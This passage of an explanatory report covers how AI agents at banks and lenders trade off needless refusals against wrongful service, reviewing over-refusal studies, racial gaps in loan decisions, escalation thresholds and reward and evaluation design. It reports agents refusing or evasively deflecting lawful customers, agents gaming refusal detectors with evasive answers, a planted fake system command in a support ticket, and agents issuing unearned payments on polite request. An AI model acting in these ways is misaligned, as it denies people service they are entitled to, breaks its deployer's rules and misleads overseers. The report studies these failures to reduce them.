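OR-Bench also found that models that rejected more harmful requests tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (-0.03) between needless refusals and harmful answers in 21 models whose weights anyone can download. On OR-Bench prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Both results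 can be correct, because the models differed and Cui and colleagues calculated the OR-Bench correlation on prompts that several leading models had already refused. The later result shows that some models make few errors of either kind, at least on these prompts.

### Refusals after a user states a role

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found that small models that courts and law firms can run on their own computers refused harmless requests more often when users said they were lawyers, even though knowing who is asking, and why, ought to help a model recognise a legitimate request. They gave four models 1,000 harmless OR-Bench requests on topics such as violence and illegal acts. In some runs, the user first claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court.

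These introductions typically raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20. The increase was significant for Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and the Swiss model Apertus, but not for Qwen 3, which had refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests to begin with. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a lawyer's polite introduction than after a statement that the usual restrictions didn't apply.

The effect also depended on language. Mentioning the supreme court raised Apertus's average refusal rate from 1.6% to 25% in French, but only from 2.0% to 3.8% in German. A bank that has tested its agent in one language can't assume the agent treats customers who write in another language the same way.

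Kucherenko and colleagues then had the models extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, in three languages. Adding the supreme court introduction raised Llama's refusal rate from 19% to 40% overall and from 19% to 69% in English. Gemma refused almost none of these paragraphs with or without the introduction, so an effect found with artificial prompts may disappear with real documents.

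Bank customers differ from lawyers working on criminal cases, but they also describe crimes, for example when a woman reports that her former partner threatened her until she handed over her card. Companies routinely begin an agent's instructions by assigning it a role, such as assistant to a bank's fraud team. The experiment didn't test such roles, but a company can do so by running the same customer messages with and without the role and comparing the replies.

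Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that models are already close to refusing requests on these topics, and that the stated role is enough to make them refuse. They leave a full explanation to later research. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a more detailed account of over-refusal in general. Developers teach models to refuse by training them on harmful requests, which also contain harmless wording. For example, a request for "a polite letter to my bank to go with these forged payslips" includes the harmless request for a polite letter to a bank, and the model may learn to associate that wording with refusal. In the experiments, the harmless requests that models refused were closer to this kind of leftover wording, in the models' internal representations, than the harmless requests they answered were.

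The wording of the refusals used in training also affects how often a model refuses. Developers' examples often combine a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with a reason. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on both refused more harmless requests than models trained on the reasons alone. Training with a fixed opening that contained no safety-related words also led to more needless refusals, so the repetition itself seems to be part of the problem. Banks' letters to refused customers tend to be just as repetitive, and an agent fine-tuned on them might also refuse needlessly.

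### Who the request is about, and who is asking

A model may refuse more often when a request concerns a certain group, or when a member of that group makes the request. These two patterns are easy to confuse, but only the second directly resembles a company turning customers away.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted each of 41 groups into 800 requests for hateful text and sent all 32,800 versions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models refused more often when the target was Mexicans, Jews or Muslims than when it was Americans, Canadians or Taoists. Since a model should refuse all of these requests, the gap is a sign of uneven protection against abuse and has little to do with customer service.

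Al Hasan and Biswas also found high refusal rates for harmless text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. The older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. These prompts are closer to what a customer might write, because someone setting up a monthly donation to a synagogue has to name it. But they came from a collection built to study hate speech, and models may not refuse payment instructions as often.

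In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two models about 2,200 openings of Wikipedia sentences to complete. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American Vernacular English or Singlish. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of those replies were outright refusals. The other 97.8% were soft refusals, such as asking for the full prompt when the user had already provided everything needed.

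Gemma gave 630 of these soft refusals to the user who claimed to be Black. After adjusting for the difficulty of each prompt, it was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse this user than the one who claimed to be white. The two messages differed by one word, so the stated race is the obvious cause. An agent that treated loan applicants this way would ask Black customers more needless questions.

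Most of the drop in soft refusals, from 630 to 116 with African American Vernacular English, seems to come from leaving out the introduction, because standard English without a stated identity led to only 95. Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a way around the model's safeguards, but only Singlish, with 16, led to clearly fewer soft refusals than standard English. These results are mildly reassuring about the earlier example of a lender whose agent refuses speakers of one dialect, although a single scripted line poorly represents how people write, and completing sentences is very different from customer service.

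### Matched loan applicants

Experiments with loan applications more closely resemble a lender's decision. Researchers give a model applications that differ only in a sign of race and compare its recommendations. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 real US mortgage applications, with six versions of each that combined two races with three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical applications. At a below-average credit score of 654, the gap was 13.3 points. The model also suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher for Black applicants.

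Differences in actual risk don't seem to justify these gaps. In a separate sample of approved loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often, yet when given their race, the model suggested higher interest rates for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar credit. Age had a smaller effect, with the model recommending approval 1.6 percentage points less often for 70-year-olds than for 30-year-olds.

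Claude 3 Opus, one of eight models in the experiment, answered nearly every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, even though Bowen and colleagues tried each prompt up to ten times. When it declined, it often objected to race being included in the application and suggested speaking to a qualified loan officer. In a lender's chat, this apparent precaution against discrimination would make some Black applicants wait for a human while white applicants got an immediate answer.

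A lender should not give its model an applicant's race, so weaker signals of race matter more in practice. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the stated race with typically Black or white names, the gap in approvals fell to 1.3 points. When they replaced it with cities with larger or smaller Black populations, they found no significant gap in approvals, though suggested interest rates still differed slightly.

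Two experiments from 2026 reached different results with newer models. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It approved 27.27% of applicants with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. The two applications in a pair received different decisions in only 22 cases, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. A test of this size would probably have detected a gap of 1.3 percentage points. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also treated the two sets of names alike.

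By contrast, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps, including in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers took 8,373 applications that real lenders had denied, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each, set in a mostly white area of the same metropolitan region with similar incomes. Llama denied the versions from minority areas 12 percentage points more often on average, and 20.6 points more often for Hispanic areas in New York.

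| Study | Model | What differed between applicants | Gap in decisions against minority applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Stated race | 8.5 points |
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Name | 1.3 points |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Gemma-3-12B | Name | 0.1 points, consistent with chance |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Neighbourhood | 12.0 points |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Neighbourhood | 4.1 points |
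| Agarwal and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Neighbourhood | 0.6 points |

Differences in the prompts may explain why the same Llama model did well in one experiment and badly in the other. Agarwal and colleagues told the models what percentage of an area's residents belonged to minorities, which is a much clearer signal than a name and one that a careful lender would leave out. They had no credit scores to include, and they acknowledge that a model may rely more on the neighbourhood when it knows little else. Tripathy and Buckmann included credit scores, but they forced the models to choose between approval and denial, so they couldn't have detected evasive answers like those of Claude 3 Opus.

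A model that denies two groups equally often can still give them different explanations. Mistral-7B had almost no gap in denials. But when it denied applications from a Hispanic area in New York both as written and with the location changed to a mostly white area, it listed "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the changed versions. A notice that gave only "Other" would hardly meet Regulation B's requirement for specific reasons. A Llama model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for applicants from some minority areas, although the prompts contained no credit history.

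Telling a model to be fair doesn't reliably help. Bowen and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated its gap in approvals and cut its gap in interest rates by about 60%. Agarwal and colleagues tested three such instructions, with mixed results. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood reduced its gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1. A reminder to comply with ECOA raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points and led it to replace specific reasons with "Other" for minority areas. These instructions might work better in a real product, because the experiment used a different chat format from the one most of the models were trained on.

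In all three experiments, the model reads a form and recommends a decision, but a customer agent can lose customers before they fill in a form. The two newer experiments also used small open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, while a bank might well use a larger commercial one.

### Polite requests that agents should have refused

A simulation of customer service found that AI agents were not cautious enough, the opposite of what the studies of over-refusal might suggest. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) had AI models build support agents from companies' internal documents, then tested the agents on 668 support tickets in 15,571 conversations with simulated customers. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

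One support ticket to a fictional airline contained a fake system command to issue a $500 travel credit. No agent issued the credit, even in the 27 runs where the builder had left out the airline's rule against obeying such commands. Other customers politely asked for exceptions that the airline's rules didn't allow, writing, for example, "Please skip the usual steps and just issue it". Roughly nine in ten agents paid these customers money they weren't owed, even when the agents had the relevant rule. Most of the agents that refused were designed to check eligibility step by step.

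This simulation comes closer to real customer service than the other studies, because the agents had to question customers, look up their records and apply company rules, and could issue payments. An undeserved travel credit breaks the airline's policy but not the law, so it isn't wrongful service in the strict sense. But a bank customer could just as politely ask an agent to skip the usual steps of an identity check, and an agent that opened the account without them could put the bank in breach of the customer identification rule. The evidence is limited to one model and simulated customers, and Devanathan and colleagues ran each set-up only once.

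The same agents also failed customers who deserved help. When a request was unclear, some closed the ticket early or handed it to a human instead of asking a question. In another test, the documents no longer stated which team handled a certain kind of request, so the agents should have left the team field alone or passed the ticket to a human. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket by sending the request to a team named only in an outdated note and telling the customer so.

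Customers who gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message fared especially badly. The agents resolved about two-thirds of tickets from plainly cooperative customers, but less than half that share from customers who corrected themselves. Many agents had already made a payment or closed the chat when the correction arrived.

These agents refused the fake command, which looked like an attack, and granted the polite request, which sounded friendly. A generally overcautious agent would have refused both. Llama 2 made a similar mistake when it judged a request by how it sounded and refused to say where to buy a can of coke. Telling an agent to refuse less often might prevent some refusals of harmless requests, but it could also lead to more improper payments. Telling it to refuse more often could have the opposite effects.

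## Training an agent to weigh both errors

Developers can train an agent's model to distinguish lawful customers from forbidden ones and to weigh the harm of each mistake, instead of telling the agent to refuse more or less often. But the model learns from scores and examples, and its training may not penalize needless refusals.

### Rewards that never penalise refusal

In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model answer many requests, gives each answer a score called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a bank trains its agent this way and cares only about preventing wrongful service. It deducts nine points whenever the agent serves a customer the law forbids the bank to serve, and scores everything else at zero. The table compares this scheme with one that also deducts one point for wrongful refusal.

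| What the agent does | Only wrongful service penalised | Both errors penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Serves an entitled customer | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses an entitled customer | 0 | −1 |
| Serves a forbidden customer | −9 | −9 |
| Refuses a forbidden customer | 0 | 0 |

If the bank penalises only wrongful service, serving a customer with a 0.5% chance of being forbidden scores −0.045 on average and refusing her scores 0, so the agent learns to refuse. It would learn the same at any chance above zero. If the bank penalises both errors, refusing her scores −0.995 on average, so the agent learns to serve her and every other customer whose chance is below 10%. This threshold is the same as with costs of $9,000 for wrongful service and $1,000 for wrongful denial.

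The bank could get the same result by awarding a point for correct service instead of deducting one for wrongful refusal, because only the difference between the two outcomes matters. Developers of general-purpose models reward helpful answers because otherwise their models would refuse everything. But those rewards are based on how useful an answer seems, which may not match the harm to someone who can't open an account to receive her wages.

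Penalising both errors still leaves loopholes. If the scoring software detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that", an agent scores −1 for explicitly refusing a customer who was entitled to apply, but 0 for sending that customer an article on how to build good credit. The agent therefore learns to be evasive. Escalation has the same problem, because an agent that isn't penalised for passing customers to staff will escalate every case that is even slightly uncertain. If one point stands for $1,000 and a review costs $300, the bank should deduct 0.3 points for each escalation and a full point for each evasive answer that wrongly denies service.

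### Raters and one-sided feedback

Many developers base their rewards on the choices of raters, people who compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the earlier example, an agent told a blind woman that federal law required a video check. A rater who doesn't know the customer identification rule may find that answer clear, polite and careful. The rater can easily imagine the fraud that might follow from a laxer answer, but raters see only the conversation, so she doesn't learn that the woman still has no account.

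Many raters dislike unhelpful answers, but they can penalise only the refusals they recognise as wrong. A company can help by showing raters the customer's file, the rules that apply to it, and a note on what would happen to the customer after each answer.

Once the agent is in use, the company learns far more about the customers it serves than about those it refuses. It sees whether a borrower repays or defaults, and an account holder's transactions may reveal fraud. When it refuses a customer, it never observes how she would have behaved.

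Suppose a bank's agent misjudges two groups of 1,000 applicants each. It estimates a 15% chance that the law forbids serving a holder of a refugee travel document, when the true figure is 1%. For newly founded import companies, it estimates 1% when the true figure is 15%. With a threshold of 10%, the agent refuses all the refugees and serves all the companies. The bank will eventually discover many of the 150 companies it served unlawfully and correct that estimate. But it gets no information about the refugees, so it keeps turning away 990 lawful customers of every 1,000. If the bank trains the next version of the agent on the customers it has served, the data won't include any refugee travel documents.

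Over several rounds of training, the bank corrects its mistaken approvals but not its mistaken refusals. Complaints provide some of the missing information about these refusals, but only from customers who realise the agent has refused them and think it worth protesting.

The bank could instead investigate a random sample of the people it refused. If it reviewed 100 of the refugees at $300 each, it would spend $30,000 and probably find about one forbidden customer, whereas the agent's estimate implies fifteen. This works because a reviewer can check whether someone is under sanctions, or is who she claims to be, without opening an account for her. Creditworthiness is harder to check, because nobody can know for sure whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants just below its pass mark and see how many repay, but it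 would have to accept some extra losses.

### How sure a model has to be before it acts

An agent with accurate probabilities still has to act on them sensibly. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models from four families on decisions people had already made. The models predicted whether a lender had approved a loan application, whether a guest had kept a hotel booking, whether crowd workers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

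Most prompts included a hint about how reliable the prediction was. For example, a prompt might say that, according to a simple statistical model, lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. By comparing hints with different percentages, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated how accurate a prediction had to be before each AI model would act on it. They define a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

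The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and it implies that the model would escalate most decisions even if its predictions were always right. Nobody had told the models how bad a mistake was relative to an escalation, but each threshold implies a ratio between the two. GPT-5-mini acted as though a mistake were about twice as bad as an escalation, while the smaller GPT-5-nano, with a threshold of 91%, acted as though it were eleven times as bad. The smaller Qwen3.5 model had a threshold of 56% and the larger one 81%, which correspond to factors of 2.3 and 5.3.

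Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold. A bank that switches its agent to another model in the same family may therefore unintentionally change how often customers wait for a reviewer.

The subject of a question also affected how often models escalated. In a test about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, six models escalated between 68% and 98% of the time, and the hint made little difference for most of them. If words such as "sanctions" have a similar effect on an agent, it may not serve a customer even when it has good evidence that she is lawful.

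DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also ran the tests without the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models' accuracy averaged 75% to 80%, but the inferred estimates ranged from 76% to 97%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78% because its errors cancelled out. Its estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low for some loan applications and as much as 27 points too high for some Wikipedia comments. A lender that looked only at the average would not notice how hesitant the model could be about loans.

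### Telling a model the costs

For two of the models, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then added a sentence to the prompt saying that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate whenever its prediction is less than 75% likely to be right. They also let the models reason longer before deciding. The table gives the share of decisions that followed the 75% rule.

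| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen barely benefited from the stated costs until it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less, so its decisions were no better overall. GPT-5-mini made some use of the costs even with minimal reasoning. The Qwen figures with extra reasoning are less precise because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used 50 cases per condition instead of 250. Still, if a company adds a cost to its agent's instructions but turns off reasoning to speed up replies, the cost may hardly affect the agent's decisions.

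Fine-tuning worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the Qwen model on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. With 70% accuracy and a ratio of 4, the model should escalate, because acting has an average cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and escalating has a cost of 1. The training covered loans, hotel bookings and comments, at ratios from 2 to 50. Afterwards, the model made the lower-cost choice in 100% of the tests on loans, comments and films, although films were not part of the training. On hotel bookings it scored 98.3% with one wording of the costs and 100% with the other two.

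Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, that was systematically too high. At a ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters most, the share of correct decisions fell to between 48% and 68%. If the true accuracy is 70% and the model invents 80%, it calculates an expected loss of 0.8 and acts when it should have escalated.

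The fine-tuned model had therefore learned to apply a rule to a figure that someone else supplied. A bank's agent seldom gets such a figure. It might have one for sanctions alerts, if the bank has recorded how many similar alerts were true matches, but it is much less likely to have one when a customer explains an unusual deposit in her own words.

The experiment also assigns the same cost to every mistake, whether the agent wrongly approves a loan or wrongly denies it. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of its answer, a review costs $300, wrongful service costs $9,000, and wrongful refusal costs $1,000. If its answer is to refuse, acting on it costs $200 on average, which is less than a review, so the agent should refuse. If its answer is to serve, acting on it costs $1,800 on average, so the agent should escalate. A single ratio of error cost to review cost can't produce both decisions, because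 the agent is equally sure in each case.

The experiment counted a model's prediction as correct if it matched the original human decision. For the loan records, which come from the online lender LendingClub, that decision was whether LendingClub approved the application, not whether the borrower repaid. If LendingClub wrongly turned someone down, a model that would also have turned her down was scored as correct. A lender that trains an agent on its own past approvals has the same problem, which adds to the effect of one-sided feedback.

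### Separate costs for each error

Yamin and colleagues gave the two errors separate costs, so their experiment is closer to the choice between wrongful refusal and wrongful service. They wrote 200 short cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. One case describes a student who has passed none of nine first-year courses. Giving her unneeded support would cost 100, and failing to support her before she drops out would cost 1,000, so a model should choose support if the chance that she drops out is above about 9%. Similarly, a customer agent should refuse a customer if the chance that the law forbids serving them is above a threshold set by the costs of the two errors.

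The researchers first asked each model five times for the probability alone and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they presented the same case with the costs and asked for a probability and a choice. This let them check separately whether a model's choice contradicted the probability it had just stated and whether the model changed its probability merely because the prompt mentioned costs.

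The six models, which had roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters, failed in both ways. When they gave short answers, between a quarter and a half of each model's choices contradicted the probability it had given, and larger models did hardly any better. Mentioning how bad each error would be also shifted the probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation, even though the evidence was the same.

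A shift of that size could decide whether a customer gets an account. Suppose an agent estimates a 5% chance that serving her is forbidden, then reads that a sanctions breach costs $9,000 and raises its estimate to 21%. The estimate has gone from well below the 10% threshold to well above it. The agent has counted the penalty twice, because it treated the penalty as evidence about her as well as a cost.

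To correct both failures, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples that combined each model's original probability with the choice that had the lower expected loss at that probability. They trained some versions to give short answers and others to work through the calculation. In the short-answer versions, the shift in probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 points, and choices matched stated probabilities more often. For five of the six models, the error rate on subjects absent from training was within 3 points of the rate on subjects included in it.

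The fine-tuned models made more errors when the costs were described in new ways. The training prompts presented the same choice in different forms, such as a bet, an insurance payment or a ratio. When the researchers left one type of description out of training, the short-answer versions chose wrongly in 16% to 43% of the cases that used it. For the three best models, the versions that worked through the calculation were wrong less than 2% of the time on familiar descriptions, but asking the same models to reason step by step without fine-tuning had already reduced their errors to between 5% and 8%. On unfamiliar types of description, three of the fine-tuned models did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. A bank that fine-tunes an agent with costs in dollars should therefore keep stating them in dollars.

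### Noticing that a cost is missing

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models can detect when a prompt leaves out one or both costs. They replaced each missing cost with an equally long but irrelevant sentence, for example that the support takes about 45 minutes to provide. The model was supposed to state its probability, identify what was missing and make no decision. In short answers, models without fine-tuning correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After fine-tuning, one model was correct in 85% of cases and the other five in at least 93%.

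Models that had learned to spot missing costs still made the wrong choice in 12% to 27% of cases that included both costs. The researchers did better with two models in sequence. The first checked whether both costs were present and, if they were, the second made the choice. Five of the six pairs reached the correct overall result in 88% to 99% of cases.

This check would be useful for customer agents, whose instructions often omit how much weight to give a wrongful refusal. The agent can report that the bank hasn't set this weight and send the customer to a reviewer in the meantime, rather than treating the weight as zero.

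The fine-tuning made models act consistently on their own probabilities but didn't make those probabilities accurate. An agent that gave every customer with a Nigerian-sounding name a 30% chance of being someone it was forbidden to serve, and refused them all, would score perfectly on consistency. The models also had only two options when the seriousness of both errors was known, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have sent difficult cases to a human. Neither experiment tested compliance with legal duties, so a model could get full marks in both while giving false reasons for a refusal or using a fact that the law forbids it to consider.

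### Limits instead of costs

A company may find it easier to agree on how many mistakes to tolerate than on how much harm each one does. Constrained reinforcement learning lets a developer maximise a reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping one or more measures of harm within limits. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a framework that allows any number of separate cost functions, so a bank could set one limit for wrongful service and another for wrongful refusal.

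In a common version of this method, the training software tries to maximise

H − a(W − w) − b(V − v).

H is a measure of helpfulness, W is the share of forbidden customers whom the agent serves, and V is the share of entitled customers whom it refuses. The bank chooses a limit w for W and a limit v for V. The software raises the penalty a while W is above its limit and lowers it while W is below, and it adjusts the penalty b in the same way for V. The penalties a and b replace S and R, and the bank doesn't have to choose their values.

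It may be impossible to meet both limits. Suppose an agent's only evidence is a document that 90% of lawful customers and 20% of forbidden ones can produce. If it serves everyone who produces the document and refuses everyone else, it refuses 10% of the lawful customers and serves 20% of the forbidden ones. Training can't get both figures below 1%, so the bank needs better evidence or a reviewer. If the bank limited only wrongful service, the agent could meet the limit by refusing more people, and the bank might never notice that the evidence was too weak.

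Published methods often limit only harmful answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that maximises helpfulness, and proves that the probability of it returning an unsafe model is no higher than a limit the developer sets in advance. The paper reports that, in tests on three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method can improve both harmlessness and helpfulness compared with earlier methods. A needless refusal counts against the model only if it lowers the measure of helpfulness. The guarantee also depends on how the developer measures harm, so it doesn't protect refused customers if that measure ignores them.

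*Every Sample Counts* (2026) limits both errors, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. It requires a high probability of refusal for unsafe requests and a low one for safe requests. The limits apply to each request separately, which matters for customers in a small group. Suppose 5% of a bank's callers use relay services, and its voice agent wrongly refuses 15% of them but only 0.2% of everyone else. The overall rate is 0.94%, so the agent would meet an average limit of 1%.

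However, the method recognises refusals by their opening words, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". An agent could stay within the limit on refusing safe requests by answering them with needless questions or irrelevant advice. A bank that adopts such limits therefore has to define refusal by what happens to the customer, which takes more work than checking for set phrases.

### Safe completions

OpenAI introduced a training method with GPT-5 in August 2025 that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits, replacing its earlier approach of training models to choose between a full answer and a refusal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person might be planning a celebration or building explosives, and the model often can't tell which. A model trained only to answer fully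 or refuse has to guess, but the newer method lets it give help that is safe in either case. OpenAI reports that this method makes models safer and more helpful than refusal training does, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses.

A lender's agent can use this when a customer asks whether she would qualify for a loan. It can explain what the lender considers and offer an application form without predicting the decision, like the employee in Regulation B's example of an inquiry. It can also tell the owner of a frozen payment how to apply to OFAC for its release.

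But customers often want an action that the agent either takes or doesn't take. A bank can't open part of an account for someone who may be under sanctions, and general information about banking doesn't help her receive her wages. A model trained to give safe partial answers may offer that information as if it met her request, even if it amounts to a soft refusal. For such requests, the bank should judge an answer by whether the customer got the service, a decision with reasons or a referral to someone who can decide.

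### Developers' published rules

Most deployers rent a model and depend on what its developer has taught it about refusing. OpenAI describes its intentions in the Model Spec, its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). An earlier version was meant to cover every reason for refusing a user or developer, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Under the October 2025 version, models were to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or a safe completion (OpenAI, 2025). By that standard, an agent that refuses a lawful account application merely because it involves a foreign passport is malfunctioning.

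OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values it is based on as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation and describes it as helping people pursue what matters to them, so a needless refusal is a failure by OpenAI's own standard. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A bank can therefore restrict its agent to banking questions or forbid it to open accounts without an identity check.

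Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Model Spec with the previous version and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged. The rules at the top now put more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". Both wrongful service and wrongful refusal can violate the law, but a model may associate the phrase mainly with wrongful service because so much public writing on compliance is about stopping criminals. The new version also includes a warning against a model "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". An agent would do this if it steered a customer away from applying for a loan because it thought she would be better off without debt.

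Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. For a customer agent, difficult cases include those where either serving or refusing might be illegal. The Spec also describes OpenAI's goals, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

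*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to shape the training of its Claude models, is more explicit about what is lost by refusing. Anthropic considers excessive caution as real a risk as harmful or dishonest behaviour, and thinks failing to help usually involves a loss, even if that loss is sometimes worth accepting. In the decision rule, R is above zero for every request.

The constitution lets operators, the companies that build on Anthropic's platform, restrict what Claude does for their customers but not turn it against those customers. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell people what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It should also refuse to take part in illegal discrimination against them. An agent that followed these rules would not hide a refusal behind needless questions, though it might still give too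 little information to meet Regulation B's notice requirements.

These documents make reflexive refusal harder to defend, but they can't establish how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one sanctions breach. The bank still has to decide that and tell its agent.

### Training the costs in or writing them down

A bank can try to build its costs into the model through training or state them in the agent's instructions. In both fine-tuning experiments, the models learned how to compare costs through training, but the costs themselves were in the prompt, where anyone could change them.

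That division suits a field where the law changes quickly. Between April and September 2026, US regulators narrowed Regulation B, stopped penalising banks over reputation risk, clarified what banks may tell customers about suspicious activity and updated their guidance on sanctions matches. A bank can rewrite an instruction on the day a rule takes effect, but to change the weights it has to gather new examples, retrain the model and check that nothing else has gone wrong. If it rents a model whose weights it can't adjust, it has to wait for the developer to change them.

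Suppose a bank raises the cost it assigns to a wrongful refusal from $100 to $1,000 because of the campaign against debanking. If its other costs are unchanged, a customer with a 2% chance of being someone it is forbidden to serve should now get an account. An agent that reads the new figure in its instructions can serve her in its next conversation, but one trained on several years of the bank's old decisions will probably keep refusing people like her until someone retrains it.

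A single model may also serve banks in different places. A bank in Idaho may have 14 days to explain why it closed an account, and a bank in Germany may have to offer a basic account to an asylum seeker. These differences can be easier to handle with separate instructions than with separate models.

Instructions have weaknesses too. The Qwen model largely ignored a stated cost until it could reason about it, and fine-tuned models struggled with unfamiliar descriptions of costs. Deployers can also forget to state a cost. Developers should therefore train models to assume that a needless refusal does harm, to notice when a cost is missing and to keep their probabilities steady when the stakes change. These habits don't depend on the current wording of Regulation B. Blocking an account after a confirmed sanctions match doesn't need to rely on the model's training or instructions, because ordinary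 software can do it.

Written costs are also easier to inspect. An examiner can read the figure for wrongful refusal in a bank's instructions and ask where it came from. If training has built the figure into the weights, the examiner can only infer it from many test decisions, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did with the implicit thresholds. Some banks may not want the figure in writing, because a lawyer for a refused customer could ask why the bank valued the customer's account at only $40.

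## Evaluating an agent for both kinds of error

A bank that has set a cost for each error still has to measure how often its agent makes each one. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't give these two rates separately, because it counts a payment to a sanctioned person and a needless refusal as one mistake each.

### Building the test cases

If a test contains only customers who must be refused, an agent can get full marks by refusing everyone. Adding lawful customers doesn't help much if all the forbidden ones have foreign names and large deposits, because the agent can still score well by refusing anyone with those traits. Test designers can prevent this by writing pairs of cases that differ in a single fact that changes the right answer.

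Suppose two applicants share a surname with someone on a sanctions list. One of them also has the listed person's first name, date of birth and passport number, so the bank must not serve him. Nothing else about the other applicant matches, so the bank should open her account. If the bank tests an agent on many pairs like this, an agent that refuses everyone will get half the cases right but fail every pair. The bank should therefore report the share of pairs in which the agent got both cases right.

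| Situation | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's surname is on a sanctions list | Nothing else matches: open the account | First name, birth date and passport number match: do not serve, and freeze any deposit |
| The lender suspects fraud | Purchase on an existing card: decline without an ECOA notice | New loan application: decline and send a notice with the true reason |
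| A very large bank's customer asks why it closed her account | State without a fair-access law: no 14-day deadline | Idaho: explain in writing within 14 days |
| A selfie check fails | Other approved methods remain: offer one | No method remains: pass her to an employee who can decide |

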